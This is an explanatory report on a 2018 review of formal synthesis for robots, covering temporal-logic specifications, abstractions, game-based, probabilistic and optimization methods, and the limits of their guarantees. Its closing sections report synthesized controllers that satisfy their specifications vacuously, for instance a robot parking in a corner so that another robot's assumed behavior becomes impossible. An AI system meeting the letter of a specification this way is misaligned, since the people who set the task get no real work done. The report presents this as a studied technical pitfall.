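# "Synthesis for Robots: Guarantees and Feedback for Robot Behavior", the 2018 review by Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman

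## How robot tasks were turned into controllers before 2018

*Synthesis for Robots* (2018) is a review article by Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell University, Morteza Lahijanian, then at the University of Oxford, and Vasumathi Raman of San Francisco. It appeared in the first volume of the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*. The article covers formal synthesis, the automatic construction of a robot's controller from a mathematically precise statement of the task. The resulting controller is correct for a given model of the robot and its surroundings. If no controller can carry out the task, synthesis produces a proof of that instead. The article considers only single robots with tasks written in temporal logic, a family of languages for describing the order of events over time.

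By 2018 robots had become much better at moving around obstacles and grasping objects, but teams of highly trained programmers still programmed them by hand for long tasks with many steps. This was slow and prone to error. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition in which robots carried out a series of disaster-response jobs. The programmers relied on extensive testing to find out whether such systems worked, but testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to try.

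Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for reasoning about what a system will do, offer two responses. Verification checks whether a system that already exists, at least as a model, meets a set of requirements called a specification. Synthesis constructs a system from the specification in a way that guarantees the system meets it. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli argued for synthesis in a 2006 talk, *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, by asking why anyone would verify a program that a computer could have constructed correctly.

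Synthesis is closely related to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal state. The tasks in the review often involve more than reaching a single goal state. They may never end, as with a patrol, or they may include how the robot should respond to an event that might not happen.

### From circuits to robots

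By Pnueli's account, the idea began in 1965, when Alonzo Church posed the problem of deciding whether any circuit with given inputs and outputs could behave as specified, and constructing one if so. Michael Rabin solved it in 1969, and Büchi and Landweber found another solution the same year by treating it as an infinite game. Around 1981, Wolper and Emerson studied the problem with specifications written in temporal logic. Both concluded that a program exists whenever the specification is consistent, meaning that at least one course of events would satisfy it.

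That conclusion holds only if the environment cooperates. For instance, a specification may contain no contradiction but require an output now that depends on a future input, so implementing it would take what Pnueli called clairvoyance. In 1988 and 1989, he and Roni Rosner therefore set a stricter standard, requiring the program to meet its specification whatever the environment does. A specification is realizable if some controller satisfies it against every modeled behavior of the environment, and unrealizable otherwise.

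Rosner showed that, in the worst case, the computation needed to meet the stricter standard grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At n = 5 that is already more than four billion. According to Pnueli, this result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time. A restricted class of specifications called GR(1) revived it, at least for robotics. These specifications have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, then the system meets its requirements". *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem, Jobstmann, Pnueli and colleagues, developed the method for digital hardware, and an early version came out in 2006.

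Roboticists had meanwhile come to temporal logic through verification. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, divided the robot's environment into regions, used model checkers (verification programs) to find a sequence of regions that satisfied a temporal-logic formula, and then translated the sequence into continuous motion. They called this last step critical, since the continuous motion must satisfy the same formula as the discrete plan. Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, later extended the approach to robots with second-order dynamics, whose controllers command acceleration rather than velocity. They designed a control law that keeps such a robot within a fixed distance of a simpler model's path, and planned that path allowing for the error.

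These robots sensed only their own position, so they did the same thing whatever happened around them. In 2007, *Where's Waldo?*, by Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, removed that restriction by including sensor readings in the formula and adopting the GR(1) method. In its first example, the robot moves among four regions and looks for Waldo in two of them. It stays put if it finds him and otherwise keeps looking. The formula's "if" half contains the assumptions that the robot does not see Waldo at the start, that it can detect him only in those two regions, and that he does not move once found. The "then" half describes the map and the task. Synthesis turns the formula into an automaton, a finite table that picks the next region from the current state and the latest sensor reading. A set of simple controllers then drives the robot from region to region.

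The larger examples in the 2007 paper, all run in simulation, show how much computation synthesis required. In one, a robot monitors a nursery within a ten-region map. When a baby cries, it looks for an adult in three other regions, then returns to the babies. Synthesis took 2 seconds and produced an automaton with 41 states. In a search-and-rescue task, two aerial vehicles patrol four regions for injured people, and a ground ambulance goes wherever they find someone. Synthesis took 11 seconds for an aerial vehicle (129 states) and 60 seconds for the ambulance (282 states).

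*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) added actions other than movement, and let the robot react to a sensor reading in the middle of a region instead of only on entering one. In one task, a robot searches four of twelve regions for Nemo. When it finds him, it turns on its camera and stays where it is, and if he disappears, it resumes the search. In a harder task with ten restrictions, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points in a workspace of 35 regions. It shows the dogs a bone, trails yarn for the cats and plays a flute for the mice.

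The herding example is the more persuasive of the two, mainly because its original rules conflicted. One rule originally required the robot to start herding any cat it sensed unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required it to start herding any dog it sensed unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same moment, the robot could not obey all three rules, so the algorithm produced no automaton. The final version of the cat rule makes an exception for dogs. A programmer coding the rules by hand might well have missed the conflict until the two animals appeared together.

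The 2009 evidence consists of sample runs, and the method assumes perfect sensors and a fully known map. Kress-Gazit and colleagues left experiments with a variety of robots to future work. They could compute an automaton of 50,000 states in about an hour on an ordinary desktop. But the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the number of sensors and actions, so a modest addition to the task can make the computation take much longer.

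Motors slip and sensors misread, so a robot commanded to turn left at an intersection sometimes goes straight. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012) addressed this problem in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*. They represented the robot as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. They tested the approach on an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot, in a reconfigurable foam maze with nine corridors and five intersections. One example task was to reach a destination through safe regions only, or through relatively safe ones if a certain medical supply was available there. Given such a task, the algorithm returns the control strategy most likely to succeed and its probability of success.

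A probability of success describes a noisy robot more accurately than a simple yes, but it depends on two assumptions. The transition probabilities must be right, and Lahijanian and colleagues estimated them with physical experiments, simulations and statistical tests. The robot must also be able to identify exactly which region it is in, so they placed radio-frequency tags around the maze. They noted that synthesizing a strategy from this kind of formula remained an unsolved problem when the robot's position was uncertain.

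The review draws on Raman's work in two areas. In 2014 she and colleagues, including Richard Murray and Sanjit Seshia, published a method for controlling systems to meet requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing how continuous quantities must behave within stated time intervals, such as "stay above this height for the next ten seconds". She also worked on how to explain failed synthesis to users. *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, which she and Kress-Gazit published in 2013, uses a robot playing hide-and-seek as its running example. The robot's instructions look reasonable, but no controller can follow them in every permitted environment. Their software highlights the sentences at fault and lets the user play the robot's part against a hostile environment. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues went on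 to give such explanations in natural language.

These lines of research had begun to converge before the review. Kress-Gazit's National Science Foundation award, according to its abstract on Grantome, aimed both to explain infeasible tasks and to guarantee success under known bounds on sensor and action uncertainty. The review puts sensor-driven tasks, probabilistic models, continuous signals and explanations of failure into one framework, along with much work by other groups. Each method in it needs a symbolic model, a specification and an algorithm, but the methods differ in which ones they use.

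### Symbols for a building

The review's running example is a robot that delivers mail in a small building with a mail room, four offices (A to D), a lounge and a hallway. The example uses ten atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each moment. Seven give the robot's location, such as "the robot is in office B". Two give its actions, picking up and delivering, and the last is true when a sensor detects a package.

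A classifier has to turn the camera's images into a true or false value for a symbol such as "package", and synthesis then works only with the symbols. Kress-Gazit and colleagues place the design of such classifiers outside their scope.

An abstraction is a finite set of symbols and transitions that represents the robot's continuous motion, actions and sensing. The simplest one in the review is a Kripke structure, which consists of a finite set of states S, a set of initial states S₀, a relation R listing the permitted transitions, and a labeling L that gives the propositions true in each state. In the mail building, R would allow a robot in office A only to stay there or go to the hallway. The labels for one delivery might be "mail room and picking up", then "hallway", then "office B and delivering". A specification is a condition on sequences of labels like this one, and doesn't cover how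 the robot steers through the doorway.

A controller that is correct for the abstraction can still fail on the real robot, for example if the abstraction has a transition from the hallway to the lounge but the robot cannot make the turn through the doorway. A simulation relation rules this out, because it means that the physical robot can carry out every transition the abstraction allows. ("Simulation" here means that one system can mimic another, not computer simulation.) The review describes three ways of tying symbols to motion, which differ in whether they ensure this relation.

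The designer partitions the robot's state space, meaning every combination of position and whatever else the model tracks, into cells that cover the space without overlapping. The cells are usually smaller than rooms. For a robot that can move in any direction, several methods construct a vector field over each cell. The field assigns an arrow to every point, and following the arrows takes the robot from anywhere in the cell into a chosen neighbor. The abstraction includes a transition only where the robot can make the move, so adjacent cells may have no transition between them. For more complicated dynamics, the usual approach is to lay a grid over the state space and compute, for each cell and command, an overestimate of the set of cells where the robot could end up. One command may then have several possible outcomes, and the controller must handle all of them. In both approaches, the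 physical robot simulates the abstraction.

**Motion primitives** are ready-made controllers for particular movements, such as driving out of office C. Each primitive i has a domain rᵢ, the set of states from which it works, and a goal set gᵢ inside that domain. It must satisfy invariance, meaning the robot never leaves the domain while the primitive is running, and liveness, meaning the robot reaches the goal set in finite time from every state in the domain. If gᵢ lies inside rⱼ, primitive j can take over where primitive i ends, and the abstraction gets a transition from i to j. Domains may overlap and need not fill the building, so someone has to check that they cover the rooms the task mentions.

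Primitives with both properties also guarantee the simulation relation. But these properties are hard to achieve. Roboticists often obtain primitives by reinforcement learning or from human demonstrations, and a learned movement that succeeds nineteen times in twenty does not have liveness. When a task depends on sensors, the robot may need to change course halfway, so the primitives must also let it switch from one to another before it reaches the first one's goal.

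In approaches that use motion planners, the designer chooses regions that mean something for the task, such as whole rooms, and initially assumes that the robot can cross between any two that share a boundary. Synthesis produces a route, and a motion planner then searches for a trajectory for each transition. If the search fails, the algorithm deletes that transition and tries another route. In *A Multi-layered Synergistic Approach to Motion Planning with Complex Goals* (Bhatia, Maly and colleagues, 2011), the high-level plan guides a planner that samples possible motions, and the results shape the next high-level plan.

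This spares the designer a detailed abstraction, which matters most for robots with many joints, where a fine grid would be impractically large. But without a simulation relation, nobody has checked in advance that the robot can make each transition, so a synthesized route may include one that is physically impossible. When synthesis and search alternate, the guarantee depends on the planner. Sampling-based planners typically offer a probabilistic guarantee that, given enough time, they will almost surely find a trajectory if one exists. If a search finds nothing after a minute, a trajectory may still exist.

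### What the robot may assume about its surroundings

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also classify synthesis methods by what they assume about the environment. Open-loop synthesis assumes the environment is static and usually leaves it out of the model. It produces a fixed sequence of states or actions, for example from the mail room through the hallway to office B. The 2005 motion planning work was open-loop. Such a plan works in a building where nothing relevant changes, but it fails if a door on the route is closed.

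In iterative synthesis, the environment may change, but the robot has a prediction of it at each round. The algorithm computes a control sequence that works if the prediction is right for the period it covers, and repeats the computation at regular intervals or when the expected environment changes. In Raman's 2014 method, for example, the robot applies only the first control input of each sequence and then solves the problem again.

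Reactive synthesis plans for what the environment might do, often treating it as an adversary, instead of relying on a forecast. The result is a strategy, a rule that picks the robot's next move from what has happened so far. For a mail robot, the strategy must cover both a package that appears while the robot is in the hallway and a package that never comes. The designer can narrow the possibilities with an environment assumption, a condition on the surroundings that must hold for the guarantee to apply. For example, the designer might assume that the sensor never detects a package while the robot is in the lounge. The searches for Waldo and Nemo are also examples of reactive synthesis.

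Lahijanian's noisy robot does not quite fit the scheme. Its corridors don't change, as in the open-loop case, but it needs a rule rather than a fixed sequence of actions because the results of its movements can't be predicted with certainty.

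## The specification languages and synthesis methods in the review

The language of a specification largely determines which synthesis algorithms can process it. In all of the languages, Kress-Gazit and colleagues distinguish two types of requirement. Safety requirements describe how the robot must always behave, such as never colliding with an obstacle. Liveness requirements describe what it must eventually achieve, such as returning to the recharging station.

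### LTL and the search for a path

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences of labels, like those the mail robot produces as it moves. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with ¬ (not), ∨ (or), ∧ (and) and temporal operators. "Next φ" requires φ to hold at the following position in the sequence. The formula φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ until φ₂") requires φ₂ to hold at the current or a later position, and φ₁ to hold at every position before then. The other operators follow from these. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for True U φ, and "always φ", written □φ, means that ¬φ never holds.

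Nesting the operators gives useful patterns, several of which appear in Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. For example, □◇φ ("always eventually φ") means φ keeps recurring, which is useful for specifying a patrol. The formula □(φ₁ ⇒ ◇φ₂) means a response φ₂ follows every request φ₁.

Co-safe LTL is a fragment for tasks that a robot can finish. It allows "not" only directly in front of a proposition, which rules out "always", and a finite stretch of behavior is enough to establish that a co-safe formula is true. The review's example for the mail robot is

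(¬Deliver) U (Deliver ∧ (OfficeB ∨ OfficeC))

In words, the robot delivers nothing until it delivers in office B or office C. Kress-Gazit and colleagues paraphrase this as delivering a package to B or C but not anywhere else, but the formula covers only the first delivery. Once the robot has made that delivery in B or C, the formula is true, even if the robot later drops a second package in office A. Permanently forbidding deliveries outside B and C would require an "always" operator.

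Synthesis begins by translating the formula into an automaton that reads labels one at a time and keeps track of progress. Three states are enough here: waiting, done and failed. A label without "Deliver" leaves the automaton waiting. "Deliver" moves it to done in office B or C and to failed anywhere else.

The algorithm then combines the automaton with the abstraction. Each state of the combined graph is a pair, such as (hallway, waiting). An edge connects two pairs only if the robot can make the move and the automaton makes the matching change when it reads the new label. The algorithm then uses an ordinary graph search to look for a path to any pair that contains "done". One such path starts at (mail room, waiting), passes through (hallway, waiting) and ends with a delivery in office B. The first element of each pair along the path gives the robot's route.

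A task such as "keep visiting both the mail room and the lounge" never ends, so full LTL needs a Büchi automaton. This type accepts an infinite sequence if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. The search therefore looks for a cycle that contains an accepting state, plus a path from the start to that cycle. The robot follows the path once (the prefix) and then repeats the cycle forever (the suffix). Tumova and colleagues call this shape a "lasso". A failed search proves that no route through the abstraction satisfies the formula.

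The translation is the computational bottleneck. In the worst case, the Büchi automaton is exponentially larger than the LTL formula, while the automaton for a co-safe formula is doubly exponentially larger. The bound is worse for co-safe formulas, even though their tasks are simpler, because the co-safe method uses a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each label. A Büchi automaton may have several, and a deterministic automaton needs extra states to track all of them at once. Tumova and colleagues note, however, that Büchi automata are usually much smaller in practice than the worst case. Co-safe tasks suit sampling-based motion planners, which have great difficulty producing a motion that closes into an exact cycle.

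### GR(1) and the game against the environment

A lasso is a fixed route, so it can't depend on whether a package turns up. GR(1) formulas can express that kind of dependence. In symbols, they read φₑ ⇒ φₛ, with the assumptions on the left and the requirements on the right. Each side may contain initial conditions, safety conditions and "always eventually" goals. A safety requirement might be that the robot never enters the lounge while carrying a package, and a liveness assumption might be that packages keep arriving. For the mail robot, the review gives two goals:

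□◇(SensePackage ⇒ (Deliver ∧ (OfficeB ∨ OfficeC))) ∧ □◇(¬SensePackage ⇒ Mailroom)

The formula is meant to make the robot deliver to B or C if it senses a package and go to the mail room otherwise, but its literal meaning is weaker. The first goal requires only that, infinitely often, the robot either senses no package or is delivering in B or C. If the sensor kept flickering on and off, the robot could satisfy both goals while standing still. Kress-Gazit and colleagues print only part of the formula, and the rest could close this gap. Still, a controller can satisfy a formula without doing what its designer intended.

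The algorithm treats the task as a game. In each round, the environment sets the sensor values, and the robot responds with its next region and actions. The safety conditions are the rules. The robot wins if it keeps achieving all its goals or if the environment stops meeting one of the liveness assumptions. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) illustrates this with a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep revisiting every room, provided that every door keeps reopening.

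To solve the game, the algorithm finds every state from which the robot can win whatever the environment does. Its basic operation takes a set of states and finds those from which the robot can force the next state into that set. Three nested loops apply this operation, and each one runs until its set stops changing, which makes the set a fixed point. In the vacuum robot's case they work as follows:

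- The innermost loop considers one door and starts with a large set of states, which it shrinks. It keeps the states from which the robot can either make progress toward the current room or stay in play forever while the door remains shut. Waiting is acceptable because a door that never opens breaks the assumption.
- The middle loop starts with an empty set and adds states layer by layer. It collects those from which the robot can reach the current room after finitely many steps of progress, unless a door stays shut forever.
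- The outer loop initially counts every state as winning. It then discards states from which the robot could reach one room but could not go on to the next, taking the rooms in a repeating order.

If every initial state survives, the algorithm extracts a controller from the intermediate sets. If any initial state does not survive, the specification is unrealizable. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) shows a three-state controller for a coffee machine. It idles until someone presses the button, then grinds, then brews and returns to idling.

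Treating the environment as an opponent makes the guarantee strong but can rule out reasonable tasks. An adversarial door could open whenever the robot is far away and close whenever it approaches, so the assumption about the door would hold but the robot would never get through. Krishna and colleagues consider this too conservative for most uses, since real doors aren't operated to keep robots out. The opposite problem is that the robot may satisfy the specification by blocking a door itself.

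Rosner's doubly exponential bound applies to full LTL. For GR(1), the time is quadratic in the number of game states, multiplied by the number of assumptions and the number of goals, according to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016). The algorithm achieves quadratic time by starting its inner loops from earlier results. Starting them from scratch would make the three nested loops take cubic time. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) notes that no known GR(1) tool had implemented the published version of this technique.

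The running time is quadratic in the number of states, which still grows exponentially with the number of propositions. The mail robot's ten propositions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false. Since the robot is in exactly one of seven regions, only 7 × 2³ = 56 of them can occur. This reduces the square of the number of states from more than a million to 3,136. Each additional independent sensor doubles the number of states and quadruples the square.

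Tools such as Slugs reduce the work by storing sets of states in compressed form, as binary decision diagrams, instead of listing every state. The computation required then depends on how well the sets compress. Conner and colleagues compared two ways of encoding a robot's capabilities. One gives each capability its own proposition, and the other numbers the capabilities in binary, which takes fewer propositions. In six comparisons across four domains, synthesis was usually faster with the binary encoding. But using fewer propositions did not reliably produce smaller diagrams or controllers, so a count like the one above gives only a rough idea of the computation required.

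### PCTL and LTL with probabilities

The game-based method works poorly for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. If a slip is possible, an adversarial environment can make it happen every time, so many ordinary tasks become unrealizable. An MDP, like the one for Lahijanian's maze robot, avoids this by giving each outcome a probability.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses requirements on the probability that something happens. The mail robot's formula is

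P>0.95 [◇(Deliver ∧ (OfficeB ∨ OfficeC))]

The specification requires the probability of eventually delivering in office B or C to be greater than 0.95. To determine whether the robot can meet this requirement, the synthesis algorithm finds the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest probability of success and checks whether that probability exceeds 0.95.

The algorithm first assigns the value 1 to states where the robot has succeeded and 0 to states from which success is impossible. For a task with a step limit, it computes the values of the remaining states recursively. The value of an action with k steps left is the average value of the possible next states with k − 1 steps left, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state is the value of its best action.

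In an example invented for this report, a robot in the hallway has two routes to office B. Route 1 delivers the package with probability 0.9 and otherwise strands the robot permanently. Route 2 delivers it with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns the robot to the hallway. Each attempt counts as one step.

The best action in the hallway depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, route 1 is better, but its probability of 0.9 misses the target. With two steps left, route 1 still gives 0.9, because a stranded robot can't try again, while route 2 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, which meets the target. The best policy is therefore to try route 2 first and, if the robot comes back to the hallway, to take route 1.

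Without a step limit, the algorithm can solve a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. In this example it finds the smallest p such that p ≥ 0.9 and p ≥ 0.8 + 0.2p. The second condition makes p at least 1, so the answer is 1. The robot keeps taking route 2, and the policy no longer depends on the number of attempts left. The time needed is polynomial in the size of the MDP, so PCTL synthesis takes little computation once someone has built the model.

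However, PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each probability statement. A task like visiting three offices in a certain order and then patrolling needs the nesting that LTL provides. LTL synthesis for MDPs combines the MDP with a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts a run only if certain states recur forever and others occur finitely often. The size of the combined model, and therefore the computation required, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

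If each round of an endless patrol succeeds with probability 0.99 and a failure is permanent, the robot has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 rounds and zero probability of continuing forever. The algorithm therefore looks for end components, which are groups of states that the robot can stay within forever by choosing the right actions. It selects those in which the robot satisfies the formula, then maximizes the probability of reaching one of them. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that finds a policy satisfying an LTL task with probability 1, if one exists. The method also tries to minimize the expected cost between repeated visits to a chosen condition, such as uploading data.

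These methods have been used on real robots. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a project that deployed mobile robots in offices and care homes, where the control software repeatedly solved MDPs as the map changed. Like the maze robot's method, these methods assume that the robot knows its state. When the robot can observe its state only partly and the task has no time limit, no algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy in general, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021).

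### STL and numerical optimization

None of the languages so far can express "within five seconds" or "at least half a meter away" directly. STL can, because its basic statements are inequalities and its temporal operators have time intervals. The mail robot's formula is

◇[0,5] (Deliver ∧ (OfficeB ∨ OfficeC))

A signal temporal logic (STL) formula can require, for example, a delivery in office B or C within 5 time units. Each formula has a robustness score, which measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates it. The score is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For an inequality, the score is the margin by which it holds. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the scores they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign.

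A simpler task is "reach office B within 5 time units". Suppose the robot's signed distances from the office's boundary at times 0 to 5 are −6, −4, −2.5, −1, 0.5 and 0.3 meters (also invented numbers), where negative means outside. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so the score is 0.5. The robot is half a meter inside at time 4, so it would still complete the task with an error of 40 centimeters there. If it had stopped at time 3, the score would have been −1.

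Synthesis reverses this calculation by looking for control inputs that give a good score. The solver needs the rule "take the maximum" as a set of linear constraints. With ρ for the score and dₜ for the distance at time t, the constraints in Tumova and colleagues' survey are:

- ρ ≥ dₜ for every t
- ρ ≤ dₜ + M(1 − δₜ) for every t
- the sum of all δₜ is at least 1

M is a very large number, and each δₜ is a switch that is either 0 or 1. The first constraint makes ρ at least as large as every distance. When a switch is 0, M is large enough that the second constraint has no effect. But at least one switch must be 1, and at that time ρ can't exceed the distance. In the example, only the switch for time 4 can be 1, so ρ is 0.5. During synthesis, the solver chooses the control inputs, the resulting path and the switches together, so the distances aren't fixed in advance.

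Adding constraints for the robot's dynamics produces a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the dynamics are linear or piecewise linear, standard software can solve it. Designers can maximize the score, or require it to be positive and minimize something else, such as energy. For an uncertain environment, the review describes a reactive version that models the environment as an adversary acting to lower the score while the robot acts to raise it. The algorithm finds environment behaviors that defeat the controller and uses them to improve it, until it converges or reaches an iteration limit.

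The number of switches grows with the length of the plan times the length of the formula. Six switches have 64 possible settings, and twelve have 4,096. Good solvers skip most of the settings, but long plans remain hard. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, still treat mixed-integer programming as the state of the art among methods that are both sound (any plan they find is correct) and complete (they find a plan if one exists). They tested a different kind of solver, which combines logical and numerical reasoning, on robots moving through a graph. It was 50% to 96% faster than the open-source solver SCIP but slower than the commercial solver Gurobi.

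For robots with nonlinear dynamics, a common alternative replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations and follows the gradient. This scales better, but the search may settle on a poor solution and miss a valid one. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) gives an example of a similar failure in an exact reformulation without switches. A robot on a line can move anywhere between −1 and 1 and must reach one of two goals. One goal starts at 1.5, which is out of reach, and the other ends at −0.5. If the search starts to the right of 0.5, it can move toward the unreachable goal and get stuck at 1. The paper's method ranks the possible ways of satisfying the formula and tries them one at a time, so a bad first guess slows the search but does not rule out a valid solution.

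### Choosing among the methods

| Specification and method | What it returns | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| LTL or co-safe LTL, automata-based | A fixed route, with a repeated cycle if the task never ends | Long tasks with ordering rules, in surroundings that don't change |
| GR(1), game-based | A finite-state controller that responds to sensor readings | Tasks that depend on events with no reliable probabilities |
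| PCTL or LTL on an MDP | A policy and its probability of success | Unreliable movement with outcome probabilities that someone can estimate |
| STL, optimization-based | A sequence of control inputs, often with a robustness score | Deadlines and distances over a fairly short period |

The methods also differ in what "correct" means. In *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) relate this to the type of model used. With a deterministic model, the guarantee covers the single run that the plan produces. With an uncertain but non-probabilistic model, the guarantee covers every run the environment could cause. With a probabilistic model, the guarantee is typically a lower bound on the probability of success.

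*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) recommends the model most appropriate for the application, which may not be the most expressive one. In a building where nothing relevant changes and the robot moves reliably, a game or an MDP adds work without much benefit. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say that motion planners or learned controllers do better than synthesis when the whole task is to reach one location in a cluttered space.

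Many recent systems combine several methods in layers. For example, a mail robot could use a GR(1) controller to choose the next room to visit and an STL program to plan each drive so that the robot arrives on time and stays clear of the walls.

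## What the review's guarantees cover and what users learn when synthesis fails

Kress-Gazit and colleagues call a controller correct if the system using it satisfies its specification in any modeled environment, at the model's level of abstraction. They add that the robot may still fail, because its physical performance depends on how closely the model matches reality. The synthesis algorithms are sound, and most are also complete, but both properties are relative to the model.

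A verdict that a task is impossible also depends on the abstraction. Suppose the abstraction treats the mail building's hallway as a single cell, and turning left takes the robot into office B from the near half of the hallway but into a wall from the far half. The abstraction has to list both outcomes for the whole cell. A controller that must never hit a wall can therefore never turn left, and the algorithm reports that no controller can deliver to office B. If the designer splits the hallway into two cells, the robot can drive to the near half first, and the task becomes realizable.

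The review calls the guarantee "a strong indicator of success", especially compared with hand-assembled controllers. It gives no supporting measurements, such as failure rates for both kinds of controller on the same tasks. It argues that synthesis eliminates human error in the implementation, which is a real gain, as the conflicting herding rules showed. But designers can still make mistakes in the specification or the model, so the strength of the indicator depends on how many failures come from those mistakes rather than from coding errors.

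Perception is one likely source of failures, and the review takes it as given. If the classifier misses a package, the symbol "package" is false and a correct controller ignores the package. Johnson and Kress-Gazit (2015), in *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for robots with sensing and actuation errors*, calculated how much such errors can matter. They started with a controller synthesized for perfect sensors and motors, added error probabilities, and used a model checker to compute the probability that the robot would still meet its requirements. (Their earlier *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* covered sensors only.)

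In the review's example, a robot must keep visiting three goals without ever being in the same region as an adversary that patrols the regions between them. The controller has 75 states and never breaks this safety rule if sensing and movement are perfect. A controller that is correct in the review's sense can still break the rule when either is unreliable. With a perfect sensor but unreliable movement, the probability of avoiding the adversary over the period considered was 0.933. With perfect movement but an unreliable sensor, it was 0.891. These probabilities were calculated from error rates supplied as inputs, so they don't measure how often synthesized controllers fail in practice.

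More reliable movement sometimes made the robot less safe. As its chance of moving correctly rose from zero to about 0.4, its probability of avoiding the adversary fell, because a robot that can't move never meets the adversary. Beyond that point, the probability of avoiding the adversary rose again.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong timing

A model that includes errors may have the wrong error rates. In the example with two routes to office B, trying route 2 first and then route 1 succeeded with probability 0.98, assuming a failed attempt at route 2 always returns the robot to the hallway. If half of failed attempts strand the robot instead, it gets a second try with probability 0.1 rather than 0.2, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.89. This misses the target of 0.95 and is slightly worse than taking route 1 immediately.

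Without a step limit, the discrepancy is larger. In the original model, a robot that keeps taking route 2 succeeds with probability 1, but the true probability p satisfies p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so it is about 0.89.

One response is to give the algorithm a range for each probability instead of a single value. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that such models arguably suit noisy physical systems better, since exact transition probabilities are hard to compute. If the designer says only that at most half of the failures on route 2 strand the robot, a method that plans for the worst case would choose route 1 and report 0.9. The user would know that the 0.95 target is not assured.

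Timing causes a different kind of failure. A discrete model treats a transition as one step, but driving to another room takes much longer than turning on a camera. *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control* (Raman, Piterman and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of handling this difference. In its main example, a robot travels to a goal through several pairs of rooms. A stop sign may appear in either room of a pair, but never in both at once, and the robot must not pass through a room with a sign.

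The first approach assumes that actions are instantaneous, and under that assumption synthesis produces a controller. Suppose the robot sees a sign in room 1 and heads for room 2. Before it arrives, the sign in room 1 disappears and one appears in room 2, so the robot turns back toward room 1. If the signs always switch before the robot arrives, it keeps turning around and makes no progress.

The second approach separates slow actions from fast ones, starts them together and checks that the state in between is safe. For instance, it detects that a camera could turn on before the robot has left a room where cameras are forbidden. The stop-sign task becomes realizable only with the added assumption that no sign appears in the room the robot is in. Even then, the robot ignores changes in its surroundings while moving, so it can drive into a room where a sign has just appeared.

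In the third approach, the model distinguishes starting an action from finishing it, and a sensor proposition indicates when each action is complete. Synthesis now fails even with the added assumption. Raman and colleagues consider this the safer outcome, because the signs could trap the robot. A controller exists if the designer also assumes that no sign appears in a room while the robot is driving to that room.

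The more accurate model takes longer to process. In their comparison, synthesis with the third approach took 2.18 seconds and produced 552 states, while the first took 0.12 seconds and produced 98. They ran the controllers only in simulation.

### Robots that make their own assumptions false

A GR(1) formula is true whenever one of its assumptions is false. If somebody locks a door that the designer assumed would keep reopening, the robot can satisfy the formula without doing any of its task, even the parts unrelated to the door.

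The robot can also make an assumption false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells. Each has to keep visiting two corners, and the walls force both through the same middle passage. The designer wants a controller for one robot and assumes that the other will keep reaching its corners. The sensible solution is to take turns, but the synthesis tool Slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to leave the lower left corner, then moves there and stays forever. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the formula is true, even though neither robot completes its task.

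In an example from *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015), the designer assumes that a door always reopens eventually, but never while the robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stays there forever, the two assumptions can't both hold. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer write in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* that synthesized systems tend to behave this way. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) sets four goals for a controller: be correct, don't be lazy, never give up and cooperate. The standard approach meets only the first.

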